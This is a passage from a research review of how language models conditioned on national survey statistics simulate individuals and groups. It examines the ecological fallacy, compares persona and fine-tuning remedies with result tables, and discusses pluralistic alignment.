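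Some evidence already suggests that misreading affects a model's simulated answers for individuals. In Wang's study, Qwen's simulated answers correlated negatively with the real individuals' answers on 11 questions, mostly those on which it had also ranked countries backwards. Repeating the test with labelled endpoints, and with the order of the options reversed, would show how much of the problem remains. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the order alone moved Phi-3's average answers by about a fifth of the scale, so they used each order for half of their samples.

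A positive v would still not prove that the country's name or statistics caused the error, because the model might give the same answers with no country in the prompt. Researchers should therefore run the test with no country, with only a country's name, and with the country's aggregate profile. If adding the profile raised v, conditioning on national statistics would be making the error worse.

Other behaviors could resemble substitution. A model might apply American correlations to everyone, or link statements merely because they are worded similarly, as GPT-4o did in Ma and Powell's study. Adding the American correlation and a measure of similar wording to the regression would help separate these behaviors from the use of between-nation patterns.

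### Controls

Researchers should run the same regression on the human data before testing any model. They would split each nation's respondents into two random halves and treat one half as if a model had simulated it. The result should be close to u = 1 and v = 0, and any departure from those values would show how much of a model's error could be sampling noise. In a nation with 1,500 respondents, each half has 750 people and chance correlations can reach about 0.07, so pairs that correlate at only 0.1 within the nation would be of little use.

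The questions must also mean the same thing in different places, a condition psychologists call measurement equivalence. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that if two language samples fail even the weakest form, in which the same questions group together in both, their scores are not directly comparable. The between-nation correlations need a stronger form because they compare averages. If people in some countries choose high numbers whatever the question, those countries will have higher averages on everything, and two unrelated values will correlate across nations. The correlation between two values could then have opposite signs at the two levels just because people in different countries use the scale differently.

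Researchers should apply this condition only to the human data when they choose the pairs. Requiring the simulated answers to meet it too could exclude cases where the model combines values wrongly, which is the error the test is meant to detect.

Finally, the test needs artificial respondents whose errors are known in advance. Independent draws from each nation's real marginal distributions should give weights of zero. A Gaussian copula fitted to the people of each nation should give u near 1 and v near 0. Researchers could also plant an ecological error by building a copula with the correct national percentages but the between-nation correlations. If the regression did not then give v near 1, a v near zero for a language model would not show that the model had avoided the error.

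## What information would a model need to avoid the error?

A Gaussian copula fitted to individual records from one nation reproduces that nation's correlations because the records contain them. National percentages do not contain these correlations, so a model conditioned on percentages needs information about individuals from another source. The remedies researchers have tried differ mainly in how much of this information they supply.

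| Remedy | What it adds about individuals | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Personas for every combination of values | Nothing | Variety among personas |
| Fine-tuning on national percentages | Nothing | Averages and spread |
| Personas with random deviations from their party | A guess at how often people deviate | The strength of correlations |
| Personas copied from real people's values | About ten real answers each | Averages, and possibly some correlations |
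| A person's own survey answers or interview | Hundreds of answers or hours of talk | Part of the error in correlations |

### Personas that describe nobody in particular

Greco and colleagues generated 93,312 personas from a list of possible answers that pairs every level of one value equally often with every level of the others, so no two of the ten values are correlated across the personas. Highly religious personas are just as likely as non-religious ones to have permissive moral views. The model that wrote the personas' biographies also chose their countries, so any correlation between values among the personas from one country reflects the kinds of people that model associates with it.

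The personas' answers to individual questions still matched real ones fairly well. Across 45 groups defined by continent, type of settlement and education, the average match was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Marginal distributions can therefore look good even when the personas' values have no realistic structure.

Greco and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations show which values people could hold together, but not how likely each combination is. They say they will consider weighting the combinations by how common they are. Weighting by national percentages alone would treat the values as uncorrelated, with each combination only as common as chance predicts. To capture the correlations, they would need to know how often real people hold each combination.

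Longer personas do not supply this information if a model invents them. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) had models write about 40,000 life stories as interviews, then matched the stories to American survey respondents by demographics. On questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, these personas improved the match with human answer distributions by up to 87%. The stories may contain realistic combinations of opinions, since the models learned from text by real people, but the models did not use any respondent's values to write them.

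### Training on national percentages

Fine-tuning adds real data. To test how far this helps, Cao and colleagues trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions, then tested them on new questions and on countries left out of the training, including eight in Africa. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a score of 1 means that the predicted and real distributions are identical.

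| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.613 |
| After fine-tuning, with a random country in the prompt | 0.786 |
| After fine-tuning, with the right country in the prompt | 0.823 |

About four fifths of the improvement remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions and, to a lesser extent, how countries differ. It scored about 0.88 on familiar questions in new countries and about 0.78 on new questions. All the models, fine-tuned or not, also understated the differences between countries.

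More survey data may help. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Suh and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a larger body of survey data closed up to 46% of the gap between models and people. But both projects train models to predict the distribution of answers to each question, and even perfect predictions of those distributions would not show how individuals' answers to different questions correlate. A developer could instead train a model on pairs of answers or whole questionnaires, but this would require individual records.

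### Percentages broken down by party

Percentages broken down by party contain slightly more information, because they link each answer to one other fact about the person who gave it. Bang and colleagues used them to build "latent-predisposition personas" for American surveys. Each persona starts with a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, but none of that person's answers to the survey questions.

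A computer then gives the personas random traits. It assigns 25% of them to follow politics closely, 35% somewhat and 40% rarely. It rates six values, such as tradition and personal success, as very, somewhat or not very important to each persona. For each survey issue, it also sets whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than others with the same politics. In line with Converse's argument about engagement and ideology, personas who follow politics closely never deviate, while those who rarely follow it deviate on 81% of issues.

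Sharpening first makes the model's most likely answer for each persona much more likely, turning a 60–40 split between two answers into about 94–6, so that the persona answers consistently if asked again. Calibration then shifts the answers within each party until they match the real percentages, while keeping the personas in the same order along the scale.

The next table gives the typical error in a correlation between two questions, calculated from the team's totals for a 14-question survey. Except in the last row, the simulated people answer about 90% as reliably as real people do when asked twice.

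| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Best other persona | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Independent draws for each party, no model | 0.21 | 0.21 |

At this level of reliability, the new personas had the lowest error of any persona type for both models on all three surveys. With Qwen, they switched sides on an issue in 7.4% of cases, close to the 8.1% for real respondents asked again ten days later. Qwen's other personas, with the settings chosen for them, switched in 15 to 18% of cases. With Gemma, the new personas switched in only 0.4% of cases.

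The new personas clearly beat independent draws on correlations in only three of the six combinations of model and survey, even though those draws ignore all connections between opinions within a party. The other personas in the table did worse than the draws, so their mistaken connections were more harmful than having none. With independent draws, however, a simulated person's answers change almost completely from one occasion to the next, which is a serious flaw.

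Bang and colleagues also left the random deviations out of the prompt and applied them as numerical shifts to the ordinary personas' answers. With Qwen, this produced about 90% of the improvement, so Qwen's understanding of the descriptions contributed little. With Gemma, it produced only about 6%.

The direction of a persona's deviation on one issue is independent of its direction on any other, so the deviations contain no information about which opinions go together. If a Republican persona is unusually liberal on climate and also deviates on taxes, the second deviation is as likely to be conservative as liberal. The method mainly weakens overly strong connections between opinions, and the pattern of those that remain still comes from the model.

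It also works only for issues that the persona mentions. When Bang and colleagues described deviations on three of the five issues, correlations involving the other two were still about 1.5 times as strong as in people. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each deviation to every question on the issue, which made correlations within an issue twice as strong as they should be.

To use the method for Germans or Indians, researchers would need percentages broken down by whatever divides people in those countries most, and an estimate of how often people deviate. Bang and colleagues tested the method only on American surveys and chose their settings using individual answers from half of one survey.

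### Values copied from real respondents

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, take a real World Values Survey respondent's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and turn each answer into a short description of what the person values. A model reads the descriptions and gives a probability for each possible answer to a new question. Averaging these probabilities over many respondents from Moldova, for example, gives a prediction for Moldova.

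The team tested this on nine countries at the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, and on the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted national averages better than the country's name or a demographic profile did. The gains were largest for countries that probably appear rarely in the models' training text, such as Ghana. For the United Kingdom, the simpler methods already worked fairly well.

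The descriptions also worked much better than listing the same person's answers as examples. Adding nationality made only a modest difference.

These personas contain real combinations of values. If religious Ghanaians are also unusually trusting, a sample of Ghanaian personas will show it. But the model still has to predict a new answer from the ones in the persona. If it predicts that a religious Ghanaian differs from a secular one the way religious nations differ from secular ones, it makes the ecological error even though the persona is accurate. Abels and colleagues report averages and spread but not correlations, so their results do not show whether this happens.

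They did find that the simulated answers varied too little, and they corrected this in two steps. The first is to flatten each set of probabilities by raising them to the power 1/T, where T is above 1, and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Flattening alone tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The second step therefore multiplies the probability of each answer r by exp(βr), which favours one end of the scale, and chooses β so that the original average returns. In this invented example, T is 3:

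| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 4% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 3.84 | 0.69 |
| Flattened | 9% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 19% | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| Flattened, average restored | 4% | 8% | 18% | 41% | 29% | 3.84 | 1.06 |

Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using only the other questions, and the corrected answers varied about as much as human ones.

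The correction cannot repair correlations, because it treats each question separately. If the model draws each answer independently once the persona is fixed, the covariance between two answers depends only on the personas' average answers, which the correction leaves unchanged. The spread increases while the covariance stays the same, so

r(after) = r(before) × (old spread of X / new spread of X) × (old spread of Y / new spread of Y)

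Suppose the correction raises the spread of both answers from 60% of the human level to 100%. Every correlation between such answers then shrinks to 36% of its former size. A correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.18, and one of −0.50 becomes −0.18. This could happen to bring an exaggerated correlation to a realistic strength, but a correlation with the wrong sign would still have the wrong sign.

### A person's own answers

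The most informative personas contain much of what a person has already said. Garzón and colleagues tested such personas by trying to reproduce an earlier study of retirement saving among 270 working Americans. That study measured how much people knew about financial planning, how much they thought about the future and how willing they were to take financial risks. It found a three-way interaction, meaning that each trait's effect on saving depended on the other two.

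Qwen3-14B received profiles of similar people from the 2004 General Social Survey. One version had seven demographic facts per person, and another had an average of 465 survey answers. The figures below are standardised regression coefficients, and those in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Predictor of saving | Original study | Demographics | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
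| Future focus | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | (0.05) |
| Knowledge × future focus | (0.00) | (0.05) | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance × future focus | 0.13 | (−0.02) | −0.09 |
| All three together | −0.19 | (−0.05) | −0.09 |

Garzón and colleagues emphasise that only the simulated people with survey answers showed a significant three-way interaction. This is weak evidence that the answers restored the real structure. The coefficient is half the original size, and it is too close to the demographic version's −0.05 for the difference to mean much. One two-way interaction has the wrong sign, and another is significant where the original study found no effect. The demographic version is closer to the original on all three main effects. Some of the mismatch may be because the simulated people were not the original participants.

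Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) offer a stronger test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, because they simulated the same people whose answers they predicted. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants then completed surveys. In a later revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions without seeing the answer it was predicting.

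| | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers predicted | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| First principal component's share | 43% | 24% | 14% |

Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. More information about each person removed about 60% of the excess correlation between attitudes, but the simulated correlations were still about 1.75 times as strong as the real ones. As Park and colleagues point out, a model can predict individuals well and still overstate how strongly their attitudes are correlated.

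The interviews also addressed a problem found in earlier work on digital twins, which are models of particular people. With demographics alone, the simulated answers matched those of a model told nothing about the person 75% of the time, and the person's own answers only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the uninformed model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The extra material did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for money, so it may be less useful for predicting behaviour than for predicting opinions.

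Fine-tuning on other participants' answers helped further. Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned this way, predicted 75.2% of answers correctly and produced more realistic correlations than Claude. When its training and prompts included only demographics, accuracy fell to 62.2%, so most of the gain depended on detailed information about each person.

### The cost in individual data

Value personas and personas built from a person's own answers both require individual data from the population the model is supposed to simulate. Group conditioning was meant to remove the need for such data. Bang and colleagues' personas come closest to avoiding that need, but they use a guess in place of the data.

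Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, or about $63,000 in total. A shorter interview might be enough. When they removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy for personas based only on interviews fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. Privacy can also be an obstacle. For the European part of their study, Garzón and colleagues had to run models on their own computers because the survey's terms prohibited sending its records to a commercial provider.

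Anyone with individual records can also calculate the correlation between two recorded answers directly, with a margin of error of about 0.1 for 400 respondents. A model is therefore most useful for questions the survey did not ask, where it has to extrapolate from the known structure.

The missing information is how often answers occur together within a country. A table of correlations contains much of it, so a developer would not always need to put individual records into the prompt. Making the table still requires interviews with people in that country. Researchers could calculate such tables from the World Values Survey's public records and use them to generate realistic combinations of values for personas.

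### Borrowing another country's correlations

For a country without individual records, a developer could combine national percentages with correlations from elsewhere. A copula can do this directly, and a model fine-tuned on individuals from one country might do it implicitly.

The evidence about whether this works is mostly indirect. Cao and colleagues' African tests show that a model can apply what it has learned about answer percentages to new countries, but the tests did not cover correlations. In the study by Abels and colleagues, nationality had a small effect, which suggests that their models connected values to answers in much the same way everywhere. The averages for Ghana still improved, although the correlations could have been wrong. Park and colleagues worked only in English with American adults, so their study does not show whether their method works in other cultures.

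In Libovický's comparison of six countries, the correlations in any two countries were closer to each other than the real American correlations were to those of the Mistral version with the most accurate American averages. Copying the correlations from any of the other five countries would therefore have been more accurate than using that model's. The model was small, though, and a current one might do better.

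How well borrowing correlations from another country works probably depends on the values involved. The main oppositions between basic values are widespread, but Rudnev and his co-authors found that the links between neighbouring values are weaker in richer countries. A country of similar wealth would therefore be a safer source of correlations between basic values. Opinions about parties or policies depend heavily on a country's own politics, so for these even a similar country could be misleading.

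## Is there an error when the model is only asked about the group?

Many uses of national value statistics do not involve simulating individual citizens. A charity planning a campaign in Jordan may only want to know what share of Jordanians would support it, and an estimate of that share is not a claim about any particular Jordanian. The strongest defence of conditioning a model on a group seems to be that the ecological fallacy requires a conclusion about individuals, so it cannot occur when the model answers only about the group.

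Epidemiologists defend studies of whole populations in the same way. *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy* (Idrovo, 2011) lists three conditions for the fallacy: the results come from population data, someone applies them to individuals, and individual data contradict them. If a study draws no conclusion about individuals, an ecological fallacy "is not possible". Without individual data, critics can doubt the inference but cannot confirm a fallacy. The third condition was not met in research after the Chernobyl accident, where studies of contaminated areas linked radioactive iodine to thyroid cancer and a later study of individual Ukrainians found the same link.

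How well the defence works depends on the task. A developer could use the same national profile to estimate a population's answers, to play one of its members or to advise a user from the country.

### Estimating a population's answers

For a question about nations, the between-nation correlation is the right one to use. In the invented survey of tradition and generosity, the two values correlate at −0.9 across nations and +0.3 within them. Suppose a nation's average respect for tradition is one between-nation standard deviation above the mean, and a model has to estimate its average generosity. The best straight-line estimate is 0.9 × √0.10, or 0.28 overall standard deviations below the mean. Using the within-nation correlation would wrongly put the estimate above the mean. The correct estimate depends on how averages vary across nations, and surveys publish those averages, so the model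 needs no individual records.

In practice, group statistics help models answer questions about the group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested how well five models could reproduce the answers of countries and American demographic groups. Every model except GPT-3.5 did better when shown the group's real percentages on five similar questions.

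The study also compared having a model state the percentages directly with having it write out 30 answers as if sampling from the group. The table gives the average distance from the real distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

| | States percentages | Writes 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 |
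| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 |

Assuming all answers are equally common would score 0.363. Every model's errors were 9 to 44% larger when it simulated the groups than when it described them. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, since 30 random draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. These models are also old, but the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra was also more accurate with direct estimates than with simulations when asked about loneliness in Italy.

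When a model shows a large gap, Meister and colleagues advise researchers to ask it for percentages and use a separate program to draw the simulated answers. This is sound for a single question, but for a whole questionnaire it would bring back the problem of independent draws.

### How the wording changes the task

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper from the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, compares prompts that resemble the three tasks. The first states that the user is from a country, the second tells the model to answer as if it were from that country, and the third asks how someone from that country would answer. The four models answered the World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and interview language, such as Jordan and Arabic.

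The scores show how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to those of real people, compared with asking the question in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative score means the answers moved further away.

| | User from the country | Persona from the country | Third-person forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
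| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The forecast worked best for every model except Claude, whose three scores were nearly equal. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the forecast beat the persona in all 13 combinations. But large changes in the answers often improved them only a little. The forecasting prompt moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.261 on average, yet brought them only 0.073 closer to the real ones. The gains were largest for religion and small or negative for trust in institutions. Qwen's forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its answers with no country named.

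The study's scoring favours forecasts because it compares one answer per prompt with the country's whole distribution. If 60% of people say yes to a question, a model that answers yes is 0.40 away from the distribution, the smallest distance a single answer can achieve. A model that played realistic individuals, answering yes 60% of the time, would be 0.48 away on average. The best score therefore goes to a model that always gives the typical answer. That is reasonable for a forecast, but in role-play it rewards the fallacy of division. A lower score for personas does not show that the model played individuals badly, and the paper says that its benchmark concerns aggregates and is "not about any individual's beliefs".

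### Playing one member

The defence no longer applies once a model has to play a particular person. Suppose the persona in the invented survey is one standard deviation more traditional than the average person in the same nation. That person's expected generosity is 0.28 overall standard deviations (0.3 × √0.90) above the national average. Being more traditional raises the estimate for a person by the same amount as it lowers the estimate for a nation.

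Even when the persona contains only a group's name, role-play can misrepresent the group as a whole. Meister and colleagues surveyed Americans about how likely they were to read various books, and had models answer as Democrats. The simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Giving the models real percentages from similar questions greatly reduced this error.

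A prompt about a culture's values can also be ambiguous. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* presents Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants reported their own values and, separately, the values they thought their community held, including ones they rejected.

One participant from Singapore considered whether a person should stay out of the spotlight. The participant ranked modesty and restraint first when answering for the culture, but put rewarding competence and achievement first and left modesty out when answering personally.

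The paper describes the personal and community answers to its questionnaires as similar but different, and plots the distance between them without giving a number. The written answers are a poorer guide to the size of the difference, because reviewers sent work back if more than 80% of a participant's paired answers were very similar.

In nearly all the cultures tested, the models' simulated answers were closer to what people thought their community valued than to what they valued themselves. A model can therefore accurately describe what a nation's people think their compatriots value and still be wrong about the average of their personal values. Research on national character has shown that the two can be almost unrelated. This error is not an ecological fallacy, but it affects estimates of the group too.

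### Advising a user from the country

Advice is harder to judge because a national average may not be the right standard. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 answers from three models on a five-point scale of individualism. On average, the answers were 0.76 points more individualist than people in the same countries say they are in the World Values Survey. This is evidence that the models generally lean individualist, but removing that lean would not make their advice suit each user. If half of a country's users were at 2 and half at 4, advice at 3 would match the average but suit neither half.

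The ecological fallacy can occur when a user reveals one value and the model infers others from it. If a user says she is more traditional than her neighbours and asks how much of a bonus to give to charity, a model that relied on the pattern across nations would wrongly predict that she is less generous than they are.

Even a person's own general values are weak predictors of what they will put first in a particular situation. When Re3Culture participants ranked the values that mattered in a concrete case, their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values would come first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Priorities also depended on the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices. An adviser would probably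 learn more by asking the user than by consulting a national profile.

National information can still be useful when giving advice. If the Singaporean participant wanted to know how colleagues might react to self-promotion, the community's perceived values would be relevant even though the participant did not share them.

### Matching a population as an aim of alignment

Some researchers want models to reproduce a population's range of opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response to a prompt as the people it represents are. They distinguish this from steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully reflects a perspective it has been given, and from presenting all reasonable views in one answer.

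Matching a distribution is a legitimate aim, for instance when a researcher wants to preserve disagreement that an average would hide. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, classified the literature by aim and by the people whose views a model should represent. Matching the distribution of a country or region was the most common combination, with 10 of 38 entries.

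Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it, that its developers must decide whose distribution to match, and that its randomness is unwelcome where behaviour has to be tightly controlled. Another limit is that researchers usually apply the definition to one question at a time, which leaves out the correlations between answers. If the prompt were a whole questionnaire and the response a full set of answers, a perfect match would include every such correlation.

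According to the appendix on Re3Culture, the joint distribution of all values is the fullest target, but estimates of it are unreliable when there are few participants. The paper therefore uses simpler summaries, including a separate distribution for each value.

### Group questions that depend on individuals

The reply to the no-inference defence is that some questions about a group depend on how its members combine their views. In the earlier example of a nation where 60% hold view A and 60% hold view B, the two percentages answer some questions exactly and leave others wide open:

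| Question | What the two percentages allow |
|---|---|
| What share of the nation holds B? | 60% |
| What share holds both A and B? | 20% to 60% |
| What share of those who hold A also holds B? | 33% to 100% |
| How likely is a user who holds A to hold B? | 33% to 100% |

The second question does not mention any particular citizen, but its answer depends on whether the same people hold both views. A model that used a between-nation correlation to estimate this overlap would be making an inference about individuals, which is Idrovo's second condition. Confirming that the result was a fallacy would require checking it against individual records.

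Questions about subgroups raise the same problem. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reversed the two figures would still get the overall share right, at 50%, but would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. If the groups were religious and non-religious people, the correlation between being religious and preferring A would change from +0.6 to −0.6. Someone using the results to decide which group to approach would choose the wrong one.

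Real subgroups can differ about as much as nations do. In the Re3Culture questionnaires, the average gap in basic values was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Smaller samples may have inflated the first figure, but a national average still cannot accurately describe every subgroup.

The gap is hardest to avoid when a model has to give a single answer for a whole nation. If it had to draft a budget for the three-bloc country, adopting each majority position would produce a plan that no citizen accepts. A coherent plan requires some idea of which compromises people would make, so its quality depends on what the model has learned about them from other sources. Without that knowledge, the model could still report the range consistent with the percentages.
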